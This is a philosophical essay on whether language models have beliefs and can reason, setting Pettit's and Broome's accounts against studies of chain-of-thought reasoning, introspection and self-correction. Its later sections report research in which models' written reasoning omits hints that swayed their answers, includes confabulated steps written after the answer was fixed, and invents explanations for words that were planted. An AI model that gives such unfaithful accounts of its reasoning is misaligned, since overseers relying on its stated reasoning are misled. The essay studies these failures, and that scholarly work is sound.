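Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a broader case against language models by listing seven differences between human and machine judgement. Among these are that people begin with perception, reason about causes, and can notice their own uncertainty. In their view, a language model takes a random walk on a graph, moving from one token to the next according to learned probabilities, and its apparent conclusion is only the point where the walk ends.

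The random-walk description is accurate but shows very little. The probability of each token depends on the whole context, so the graph needs a separate point for every possible context. There are far too many contexts for a model to store a set of probabilities for each, just as there are too many possible conversations for it to store them all, as Block's machine does. The model must calculate the probabilities, and the graph doesn't show how. We could also describe a person's typing as a random walk if we knew how likely she was to type each word after the ones before. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look at the calculation instead. They argue that models form internal features that connect the different ways something can appear, and that this resembles the kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections.

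Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones, and that its statements of uncertainty don't reflect any internal confidence. Both claims are too strong. Probes can separate many true statements from false ones, though they don't always detect truth, and in Smolin and Wilder's study the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted most of their decisions. A model has to produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know", just as a witness ordered to answer can say that she doesn't know.

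The claim that models lack causal understanding rests partly on experiments in which models did much worse with unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. But people also do much worse on Wason's selection task when the rule is about letters and numbers than when it is about catching cheats. A drop of this kind shows that an ability is limited, not absent.

### Whether the model acts on the reason it gives

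Even if a model can state a good reason for its answer, the answer might not be based on that reason. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it. A student who hears a sound explanation, ignores it and guesses the right answer has a true belief and a good reason available, but the belief isn't based on that reason.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) looked for this connection in language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. The model saw measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was causing a problem, chose a remedy and saw the result. In one task, it tried to make small programs run faster by changing the instructions given to a compiler, and the measurements were only indirect signs of what the hardware was doing. In the other, it adjusted the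 settings for training a small image classifier and could see the loss directly.

On the compiler task, 72% of the model's actions helped, but only 41% of its explanations matched the changes in the measurements. On the training task, 60% of its actions helped and 90% of its explanations matched. In one case, the model tried to speed up a program by reducing cache misses (when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory). The program became slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. In another, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but after its remedy, the loss on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

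The 90% figure is further evidence against the claim that models have no grasp of causes, though a matching measurement can be a coincidence. Chacón Sartori concludes that the models' actions aren't properly based on their explanations, and offers this as an illustration of Sambrotta's view. The figures don't show this, because they measure how often the explanations were right and how often the actions worked, not whether the explanations led to the actions. A doctor who acts on her diagnosis may be mistaken and see the patient recover anyway, or be right and choose a treatment that fails. To test whether the model acts on its explanation, an experimenter could replace its hypothesis about cache misses with a different one, leave the measurements as they were, and see whether the model chose a different remedy.

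## Being rational and being able to reason

A model that chose its remedy because of its hypothesis would have moved from one state to another that fits the first. The philosopher Philip Pettit doesn't think that is enough for reasoning. In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), he distinguishes being rational from being able to reason. He thinks that every believer must be rational to some extent but that few believers can reason. If he is right, a network could have beliefs without being able to reason.

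### The robot and the cylinders

Pettit sorts the standards of rationality by what they connect. Attitude-to-evidence standards require beliefs to fit the evidence, so someone who hears what sounds like rain on the roof should believe it is raining and change her mind if she finds the noise comes from a hose. Attitude-to-attitude standards require beliefs and desires to fit one another, which rules out believing both that a shop is open and that it is shut. Attitude-to-action standards require an agent to do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. A system is rational if it generally meets these standards in normal conditions, by whatever mechanism.

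Pettit's example is a small robot on wheels, with cameras that scan a table and arms that can lift things. Some cylinders on the table are standing and others have fallen over. When the robot detects a fallen cylinder, it rolls to it and sets it upright. He says the robot wants the cylinders to be upright and believes of a particular cylinder that it has fallen.

A sunflower also does something for a purpose when it follows the sun, but in *Minds that speak decide about how to judge and what to think*, Pettit doesn't count it as an agent. An agent pursues its purpose in varying circumstances, so it has to register how each case differs and adjust. In another version of his robot example, the robot sets bottles upright and must allow for each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. He calls the state that does this a representation. The robot can also fail by his standards. Odd lighting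 might mislead it about where a bottle is, or it might see the bottle correctly and knock it off the table.

It is reasonable to doubt that such a simple machine believes anything. A belief about a fallen cylinder would explain many different movements, as Bennett's unity condition requires, but those movements all serve one goal. If that is the problem, giving the robot more goals and senses would fix it, and the robot still wouldn't need to reason.

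### One inference made in two ways

Suppose a red lamp comes on when the table is about to tilt. The robot has one unit that is active when the lamp is on (call this p) and another that stores the information that if the lamp is on, the table will tilt (if p, q). Each sends a signal of 1 to a third unit, which becomes active only if the total is above 1.5, so it needs both signals. When active, the third unit makes the robot brace for a tilt (q). The engineers built the robot so that it always goes from "p" and "if p, q" to "q", but nothing in it represents that the first two claims support the third.

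Now suppose a woman believes that the museum opens every weekday (p) and that today is Tuesday (q). She finds the doors locked and concludes that the museum is closed today (r). She then realizes that p, q and r can't all be true. This new belief is about the three propositions themselves, and Pettit calls such a state a meta-propositional attitude. She asks which of the three is wrong. She had her Monday class yesterday, so it must be Tuesday, and the doors are certainly locked. She therefore gives up the belief that the museum opens every weekday.

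According to Pettit, reasoning requires attitudes about propositions, such as the belief that one proposition follows from another or that the evidence supports a proposition. A reasoner must also be able to ask itself questions about these matters and be disposed to adjust its attitudes to fit the answers. He calls a system that can do all this ratiocinative. The robot isn't ratiocinative, because it has attitudes only about lamps, tables and cylinders.

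The robot would get rid of inconsistencies as reliably as the woman does, or more so, if engineers gave it a unit that switches off the weakest of p, q and r whenever all three are active. Tekülve and Schöner's painting robot switches off a failed belief in a similar way. But the woman, unlike the robot, set out to get her beliefs right. Pettit told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that a dog's beliefs change all the time as it runs about and sees a rabbit, but that the dog doesn't try to do anything in order to form a belief. He reserves the word "thinking" for that kind of effort.

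The difference also matters when a system fails. If the robot leaves a cylinder lying in plain view, it has broken a standard and nothing else it does shows sensitivity to that standard, whereas a person can be responsive to a standard she has just broken. For example, a gambler might bet on black because the last nine spins came up red. When a friend objects, she admits that past spins don't affect the next one and that she is being silly. Pettit counts this acknowledgement as a way of responding to reason, even if she leaves her chips where they are.

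Admitting a mistake is evidence of rationality only if the admission is selective. A parrot trained to say "my mistake" whenever somebody frowned would admit to errors it had never made. The gambler, by contrast, would defend her bet if her friend's criticism rested on a miscount of her chips. Pettit's point therefore gives a second way to show rationality only to systems that can tell fair criticism from unfair.

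### Why Pettit thinks it takes language

We can believe that the museum is closed without thinking about the proposition that it is closed. To ask whether that proposition is consistent with two others, we need a way to think about the proposition itself, and Pettit thinks sentences provide one. Once we can say "the museum is closed today", we can consider whether what we said is true, and what else would have to be false if it were.

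In *When Minds Converse*, Pettit tells a story about how creatures like us might have come to do this. He imagines humanoids much like us but without language, and asks what would probably happen if they acquired a simple one. They would tell each other where the fish were running. They would have to be truthful and careful, or nobody would be reliable in return. If someone were asked about an animal in the distance, she would stand up and look harder, and in answering "lion" she would learn something herself. She could then easily start asking herself such questions when nobody else was there. On this view, we first learn to answer other people, and thinking is the same skill applied to ourselves.

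Disagreement would add to the pressure. O'Madagain (2026), reviewing the book in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, gives the example of two hunters who disagree about whether the deer are in the valley or on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle it, so each has to find out what evidence there is for his claim.

Pettit offers this as a thought experiment, and Rakoczy asks how one could turn such an armchair genealogy into psychology. O'Madagain and his colleagues have done some of that work. They gave three- and five-year-old children two pieces of evidence about where a marble was hidden, and in some trials the second contradicted the first. The three-year-olds didn't check, but went by whatever they had seen last. But when a partner got the conflicting evidence, and a child saw the partner choose the other place, the child was much more likely to look again. We would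 expect this from Pettit's story.

Great apes, by contrast, looked again more often than the three-year-olds did when their own evidence conflicted, and largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that disagreement in conversation is only one way of coming to weigh evidence, and that an animal that often meets confusing signs of food might come to do so without it. He also cites experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues in which chimpanzees abandoned a belief after discovering that the evidence for it was faulty.

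Pettit can reply to the first of these results that an animal might hesitate and look again because conflicting signals delay its choice, just as our robot might have a unit that sends it back for another scan. Looking again would then be part of the animal's design, and not a sign that it had asked itself anything. The difficulty for Pettit is that the same could be true of the children. The chimpanzees that gave up a belief when the evidence for it proved faulty are harder to explain in this way, because they seem to have responded to a fact about their evidence rather than to another fact about the food. It would be rash to rule out that something without language can do part of what Pettit calls reasoning.

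### Achilles and the tortoise

Some critics think Pettit asks too much of reasoners even if we leave animals aside. An example from Broome (2016), in *Responses*, shows why anyone would require an attitude about propositions. You see the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this makes you remember that a building stood there long ago. One belief has caused another, but you haven't inferred from the sun's position that there was a building. Something must distinguish this case from a real inference.

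In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian proposes the taking condition. To infer something, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. If a thought about the sunset leads you to a thought about a building, but you don't take the first to support the second, you have made no inference.

But if taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, it may be just another premise. Lewis Carroll described the resulting regress in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He asks why he must accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts this as another premise, C, and asks why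 he must now accept Z. Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, which becomes D. The list of premises keeps growing, and the tortoise never reaches the conclusion.

Most philosophers draw the lesson that a thinker must at some point move from premises to conclusion without consulting a further premise. Broome accepts that someone who infers one belief from others has a linking belief that the premises imply the conclusion, but he says this belief can't do the same job as the premises. Boghossian tried to explain taking the premises to support the conclusion as following a rule, and was inclined to think that rule-following can't be analysed further.

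This bears on a common objection to networks, that their inferences are "just in the weights". The tortoise's question doesn't arise for the unit that took our robot from the lamp to the tilt, because the unit has no list of premises to add to. If Carroll is right, the woman outside the museum must also make some steps in that way. A ratiocinative system must make many steps by design, since it can't reason about every step it takes, but it can stop to examine some of them.

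### Broome's disagreement with Pettit

Broome thinks that Pettit mistakes a side effect of reasoning for reasoning itself. On Broome's account, to reason is to operate on the contents of your attitudes by following a rule. If you are disposed to go from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the snow will melt" to "the snow will melt" in this way, we may say that you implicitly believe the first two imply the third. Broome accepts Pettit's argument that this belief is meta-propositional, so he agrees that everyone who reasons from beliefs to beliefs has a meta-propositional attitude. But he denies that this attitude makes the process reasoning. By analogy, he says, being human is essential to having the right to vote, and humans are bipeds, but having two feet has nothing to do with the right.

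His better argument concerns reasoning about what to do. Suppose you intend to raise money for famine relief, and believe that the best way is to run a sponsored marathon. Your reasoning ends in an intention to run one. A linking belief would have to be that if you raise money for famine relief, and running is the best way to raise it, then you run. You might not believe this, because you know that you don't always take the best means to your ends. Even if you did, the belief could just as easily lead you to predict that you will run as to decide to run. A belief about what rationality requires of someone with such intentions would make the right connection, but a child can work out how to get what she wants before she has any idea of rationality, belief or intention.

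Broome was answering an earlier paper, *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, in which Pettit argued that the two theories are much alike and that Broome's is consistent with the meta-propositional view Broome rejects. Pettit's argument has some merit because of what Broome requires of someone who follows a rule. A pupil might answer "1004" to the question "1000 + 2" because he is picking a number at random, or because he thinks that this is how one adds 2. The answer seems right to him only in the second case. An answer seems right to someone, in Broome's sense, only if he recognises that there are wrong answers, that his might be one of them, and that it would make sense to check.

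Broome also needs to distinguish an answer that seems right to the pupil from one that is right by the pupil's own rule. He does this by considering what answers the pupil would give if he did the sum repeatedly. Suppose the pupil adds a long column of figures ten times, gets 4,812 eight times and gets two other answers once each. All three answers seemed right when he reached them, but he is steadily disposed to give 4,812, so the others were slips by his own standard, even if his arithmetic is so odd that 4,812 is not the true sum. Pettit objects that this doesn't solve Kripke's problem of what fixes the rule. Broome replies that he was trying to explain how reasoning can be something a person does, which is a different problem.

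Broome seems right that a belief linking premises to conclusion doesn't drive reasoning, and the marathon is a convincing example. But recognising that one's answer might be wrong is close to having an attitude about a proposition. The two philosophers disagree about small children planning how to reach a biscuit, but they have no reason to disagree about the robot, because it doesn't consider how its premises relate to its conclusion or recognise that it might have got the conclusion wrong.

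### Whether reasoning makes anyone more rational

If rationality can come from design, the obvious use for reasoning is to correct any irrationality that the design leaves. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) examined this idea in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* by stating Broome's theory in mathematical terms.

An attitude can be represented as a pair of a content and a type, such as (it rains, belief) or (I stay dry, intention). A preference has two contents, as in (I swim, I eat, preference). All the attitudes a person has at one time form a set, C. Reasoning, in Broome's words, is a process in which "some of your attitudes cause you to acquire a new attitude", so a rule of reasoning has some attitudes as premises and another as its conclusion. If C contains the premises, applying the rule adds the conclusion to C. For example, someone who believes it is raining, intends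 to stay dry and believes that staying dry requires an umbrella may add the intention to carry one.

Requirements of rationality come in several structural types. Under a closedness requirement, anyone who has certain attitudes must have a further one. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. A consistency requirement forbids certain combinations, such as believing both p and not-p. A completeness requirement demands at least one attitude from some range, as when choice theorists assume that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Dietrich and colleagues prove theorems about each type and conclude that reasoning can achieve closedness but not consistency or completeness.

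Reasoning of this kind can't remove an inconsistency because it only adds attitudes. If C already contains a belief in p and a belief in not-p, a larger C will contain them too. Such reasoning can't secure completeness either, but for a different reason. Suppose someone has no view about how tea compares with coffee, and none of her other attitudes bears on the matter. A rule that gave her a preference for tea without any premises would also give that preference to someone who already preferred coffee, making him inconsistent.

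The result is a problem for the example of the woman outside the museum, which was meant to be a model of reasoning. She believes that the museum opens every weekday, that today is Tuesday, and that the museum is closed. From the first two beliefs, she can infer that it isn't closed. She then believes both that it is closed and that it isn't, which leaves her worse off than before. To make progress, she has to give up a belief. Gilbert Harman had long argued that logic can show that her three original beliefs conflict, but not which one she should give up.

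One could extend Broome's theory with rules that remove attitudes, and many philosophers do count dropping a belief as a possible outcome of reasoning. But a distinction in *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras, 2022) shows the difficulty. Reasoning about one's attitudes reveals what they are and how they are related, whereas reasoning in attitudes forms new ones. The woman can discover that her beliefs conflict by reasoning about them, but the discovery doesn't by itself change any of them. She might go on believing all three, as people do with their political views.

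Pettit's account allows for this, since it includes a disposition to adjust to the answers as well as the ability to ask the questions. That disposition has to be part of the reasoner's design, like the steps in the tortoise's argument. One system could be very good at spotting contradictions in its own views but very bad at removing them. Another might never notice a contradiction because it seldom had one. The second would be more rational, though only the first could do any part of what Pettit calls reasoning.

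### A single pass through a network

A classifier makes a single pass from input to output for each photograph, and a language model makes one for each token. A single pass can meet many of Pettit's standards. The classifier's output changes with the evidence in the photograph. A language model that gives "mortal" a high probability after the premises about Socrates has made a transition that meets an attitude-to-attitude standard. If a program acts on either model's output, the action can suit some end.

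A pass could even include a kind of check, in which a later layer compares two signals computed by earlier ones and suppresses the weaker, as our robot's extra unit did. But an ordinary network applies the same number of layers to every input, easy or hard, so it can't notice that a case is difficult and decide to look again. The comparison helps make the output rational, but the network doesn't carry it out in order to get its view right.

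Broome's test has the same result for the wolf classifier. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph, so its answer can never differ from the one it is steadily disposed to give, and it can't make a mistake by its own standard. A language model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different answers to the same question. Sometimes one answer comes up far more often than the rest, which means the model is steadily disposed to give it, but that doesn't amount to recognizing that an answer might be wrong and is worth checking.

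It is therefore reasonable to deny that a single pass is reasoning, on either philosopher's account. Many people would go on to say that a network which doesn't reason has no beliefs. Pettit's distinction blocks that step, because most of what makes someone a believer is that her attitudes fit the evidence, one another and her actions, and a mechanism can secure this without any questions being asked. If the wolf classifier has no beliefs, the reason is that it can do only one thing with what it detects. (A language model that writes out its steps and then reads them back is no longer making a single pass, so it may be able to do more.)

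### Belief without judgment

The step from "it doesn't reason" to "it doesn't believe" would be sound if belief were tied to judgment, the act of making up one's mind that something is so. *Belief and Judgment* argues that to believe something is to represent it as what one should represent as true, and that the clearest examples of belief are judgments. Nobody can clearly and distinctly judge both a proposition and its contrary to be true at once. Pettit's robot represents a cylinder as fallen, but it doesn't represent this as what it ought to think, so on this view it would have no belief.

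Declan Smithies goes further. *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments* explains his view that a belief is only a disposition to cause conscious judgments. On this view, a network that is never conscious would have no beliefs, however well it reasoned.

Such theories have difficulty with cases where people's actions don't match their judgments. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon sincerely judges that it will hold her, yet edges along it clutching the rail. If her judgment determines what she believes, she believes that she is safe, and her fear is something other than a belief. Philosophers who take this view usually say that the judgment is more sensitive to evidence than the state behind the behaviour, or better connected to the person's other thoughts, which was Stich's test for belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* examines such cases and replies that our ordinary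 beliefs meet both conditions imperfectly. It recommends an account of belief based on action.

Pettit also explains belief in terms of action. On his account, to believe that p is to be reliably disposed to act as if p were true when pursuing one's goals. To judge that p is to assert it sincerely and carefully, aloud or to oneself. People normally believe what they judge to be true, since nobody would rely on speakers who didn't act on what they told others. He allows for exceptions, such as a casino gambler who judges that earlier spins of the wheel don't affect the next one but still bets as if they did.

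This gives people a limited kind of control over what they believe. We can't just decide to believe that the museum is open, but we can decide to settle whether it is, look up the opening hours and make a judgment, knowing that a belief will come with it. Pettit describes this as being able to make up one's mind, and "not just have it made up for me". The robot doesn't have this control when it forms beliefs automatically from its camera input, and much the same is true of us when we open our eyes in the morning.

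Judgment and belief also differ in form, since a judgment is for or against, while a credence can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Pettit connects them through the stakes. Suppose eating a mushroom would give you a pleasure worth 1 point if it is safe and a stomach ache worth minus 9 points if it isn't. Eating it is worthwhile if your credence that it is safe is above 0.9. At 0.95 you can act as if you were certain, so you may simply say that it is safe. If the harm were 999 points, you would need a credence above 0.999, and at 0.95 you should no longer say so. A judgment therefore corresponds to a range of credences, which shrinks as the stakes rise.

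A language model might have something like credences without judgments. Smolin and Wilder's results for strong models are the sort of evidence needed for belief on Pettit's account. If the models' unqualified statements were also judgments in his sense, the models should make fewer of them as the penalty for a mistake rises. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* grew no more careful under severe penalties, so they seem to have lacked this connection.

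## Whether a model's written reasoning is reasoning in this sense

A language model that writes out its steps can state a claim, compare it with another and go back over both, which a single pass through a network can't do. The resulting text may not be reasoning in Pettit's sense, even though it often reads like a person thinking aloud.

### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. As with any text it writes, each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. Each token still takes one pass through the same number of layers, but the passes that produce 408 can use the 340 and the 68. The model can also use more passes on a hard problem than on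 an easy one by writing more.

Most of these models learn by reinforcement learning (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). In a common version, a program checks the final answers, and training reinforces the text that led to correct ones. Other models learn by copying the chains of thought of a model trained this way. Neither method checks whether the text describes how the model reached its answer.

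We can't tell from a good result what kind of process produced it, since a pocket calculator gets its sums right without reasoning. This applies even to very good results, such as the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture is a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

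Pettit's reasoner has attitudes about how propositions are related, asks itself questions about them and adjusts to the answers. We can turn this into four tests for a model's written reasoning. The text should state both claims and the relations between them. The stated relations should affect the conclusion. The model should be able to report what it is committed to, because it can't check a view it can't identify. It should revise something when it finds a conflict.

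### Stating how claims are related

In one test, von Recum and colleagues had a model start on a problem that asks for a two-digit number N. Putting a 5 in front of N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The researchers then inserted a false claim into the model's text, that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and wrote that the problem gave a different relation.

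That sentence is about a claim and rejects it because it conflicts with another claim. The woman outside the locked museum did something similar when she realised that her three beliefs couldn't all be true.

This is the easiest test to pass, since even a logic textbook, which has no attitudes to anything, is full of statements about which claims follow from which. Still, Pettit thinks that sentences are what allow us to think about propositions, and a reasoning model produces sentences, whereas the wolf classifier doesn't. We need to know whether those sentences affect how the model reaches its answer.

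### Whether the answer follows the steps

People sometimes write out an argument after they have made up their minds, and a model might do the same. One way to test this is to change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed steps in a model's written reasoning on 250 puzzles about made-up names. A simple puzzle might state that Dax's tutor is Wug, that Wug's rival is Blick and that Fep's rival is Tarn, then ask for the rival of Dax's tutor. The model writes "Wug" as its first step and answers "Blick". If we change the step to "Fep" and let the model continue, it should answer "Tarn" if it is using the step. Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights, gave the predicted answer in 88% of 873 cases. If the change had merely disrupted the model's reasoning, the model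 would seldom have given that name.

The researchers also left the written word alone and replaced only the model's activations at that word with activations from a run in which the step had been different. The answer then changed as predicted in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they put the same activations in a random place. They conclude that editing the text exaggerates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, but the original word was still in the text in this second experiment, so the model had conflicting information. That could account for some of the difference between the two experiments. There is more reason for doubt with a weaker model of 1.7 billion weights, whose answers depended less on what it had written as the puzzles got harder. Replacing its activations worked in 68% of cases for puzzles with two steps but only 30% for puzzles with six.

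Every step in these puzzles is needed, whereas longer chains of thought often contain repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interfering with a single step in such a chain rarely made a meaningful difference, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. The model may still have used the step, just as a jury may consider two witnesses who agree even if it would have reached the same verdict without one of them.

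*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives better evidence that some of the text doesn't contribute to the answer. Its experiments cut chains of thought short at steps classed as confabulated and at other steps in the same chains. Cutting at a confabulated step was more likely to leave the answer right, or even to improve it. Many such steps therefore seem to come after the model's answer is fixed. Similarly, a man who has decided to buy a car may go on listing its advantages. He isn't reasoning at that moment, but we don't conclude that he never reasons.

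### Influences that the text leaves out

An answer can also depend on something the chain of thought never mentions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from 2023 in which the prompt contained several multiple-choice examples, all with the right answer listed first. The models began to favour the first option in new questions.

Later experiments add hints to the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option, chosen at random from those the model didn't pick without the hint. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and we can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

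How often models mention such hints depends partly on whether one checks the chain of thought or the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Models mentioned the hint in the chain of thought in about 88% of these cases, but in the answer given to the user in only 33%. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), by contrast, models mentioned hints in 21% of 1,908 chains of thought. When asked afterwards, they confirmed 99% of the time that they had seen the hint. This is weak evidence of what they had taken into account, because they could answer by looking at the prompt again.

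Counting mentions of a hint can mislead, since a model may bring up the hint only to reject it. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore uses other models to judge whether the reasoning depends on the hint. A hint might also affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps, so that no single step looks wrong. It tests this by stopping the reasoning at different points and having the model continue repeatedly from each, which shows how much a given sentence changes the distribution of answers.

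If a hint changes the answer by changing the steps in this way, the model still passes the second test. The test requires the steps to affect the conclusion, but it allows other influences too. People would fail a stricter test that ruled those out. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. A hint that changed the answer without changing the steps would count more against the model, because the steps would then be irrelevant to the answer.

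### Reporting what it is already committed to

The shoppers could say which stockings they preferred but not what had caused the preference. It is hard to tell how much a model can report about itself, because its training text contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, and it could produce similar descriptions whatever was happening inside it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem by changing a model's activations in a known way and then asking the model about them.

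In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations after a request to talk about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern of activity for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A report counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something before using the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

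Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can report a commitment. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply "bread" for it. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up an explanation for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activity, and not only on whether the word suited the sentence. But because the model sometimes made up explanations, we can trust little of the rest of such a report.

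*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies models whose weights are public to find the source of their ability to detect injected thoughts. In Gemma 3 27B, some features of the model's activity respond to an injection and suppress others that would make the model deny detecting one. Before its training as an assistant, the same model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared when training began to compare better replies with worse ones. So the mechanism is real, but detecting a disturbance is very different from knowing what one believes.

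Other researchers doubt that models have any special knowledge of themselves. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this definition is too weak, because it would count someone as introspecting when she reads a thermometer and says that she has a fever. They require a system to learn about itself more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less. In their experiment, each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature, the setting that determines how randomly a chat program picks tokens, was high or low. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always said "high" after writing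 a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did. But a chat program applies this setting after the model has calculated its probabilities, so it is not surprising that the model has no inside information about it.

Comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities is a fairer test. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 models pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better. If a model can access its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of an almost identical model. The answers didn't, though most were correct. One could object that these probabilities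 are more like the stored rules of grammar in Stich's example than like beliefs, and people can't report those rules either.

Models' failures to predict their own behaviour are harder to explain away. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers about themselves fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour, with scores of 0.27 and 0.25. They seem to have been describing language models in general. *Looking Inward* (2024) had found more self-knowledge. A model trained to predict its own responses to imaginary situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But models had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, though the ability varies between models and tasks.

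But a reasoner may not need privileged access. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that we usually find out what we believe by thinking about the world. If someone asks the woman whether she believes that the museum opens on weekdays, she considers whether it does. A model can likewise write down its answer to a question and compare it with other things it has written. Anyone else could read that answer too, so this may not count as introspection, but the model can still use it to check its views against one another. This method can't reveal a leaning that the model wouldn't state in answer to any question about the world, such as a preference for the first option. The third test therefore has a mixed result, and models report their opinions much better than they report what influences them.

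### Finding and correcting mistakes

Language models used to be bad at correcting themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models often changed right answers to wrong ones when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues then found that models could fix a mistake if someone told them where it was, but had trouble finding it themselves.

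The models in those studies weren't reasoning models. Von Recum and colleagues found a large improvement when they gave newer models Tyen's test, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a chain of thought on five kinds of problem. Depending on the kind of problem, GPT-4 had found the wrong step between 17% and 62% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it between 64% and 92% of the time. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 had scored 44% and o3 scored 91%.

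Their main experiment tested whether models correct mistakes as they work. They chose 600 math problems that all nine models could solve, stopped each chain of thought at one of five points, and added a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of an unrelated chain of thought. The model then continued eight times from the altered text. Most models recovered almost every time, if recovery means getting at least five of the eight answers right. The two strongest recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between each.

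After most of these changes, the models expressed doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before. The share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. The models didn't always reject what they doubted. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait", worked out that the step was right, and carried on from it. This model seems to have been selective, like the gambler who would defend her bet against unfair criticism.

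The researchers had introduced these mistakes themselves, however. In one case, they replaced a step with the beginning of a chain of thought about bias in machine learning. The model followed it for a few sentences and then wrote that it had gone "a bit off track", although the researchers had chosen the new subject. Models also corrected one another's text. The smallest model recovered in 65% of cases when it continued its own altered reasoning, while the much stronger QwQ-32B recovered in 97% when it continued the same text. Models thus correct the text in front of them, whoever wrote it. This falls short of recognizing a mistake as one's own, which Davidson wanted, but it may be enough for Pettit, who asks only that the system adjust its attitudes to the answers it finds.

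The results with made-up names are less favourable. In that puzzle, the prompt said that Dax's tutor was Wug. When the researchers changed the step to "Fep" and the model answered "Tarn", it relied on a step that contradicted the prompt. The 88% therefore counts against the model on the fourth test, even though it helps on the second. A good reasoner has to rely on its steps and still be ready to reject one. The instructions may partly explain the result, because they asked for a plain list of steps followed by an answer, which left the model little room to reconsider.

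A model may also find a problem and do nothing about it. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, cite a study of sixteen models whose knowledge of their own abilities often failed to change after feedback or to guide what they did. A model that can tell it is probably wrong but goes ahead anyway meets only half of Pettit's requirement.

### Whether the text only imitates reasoning

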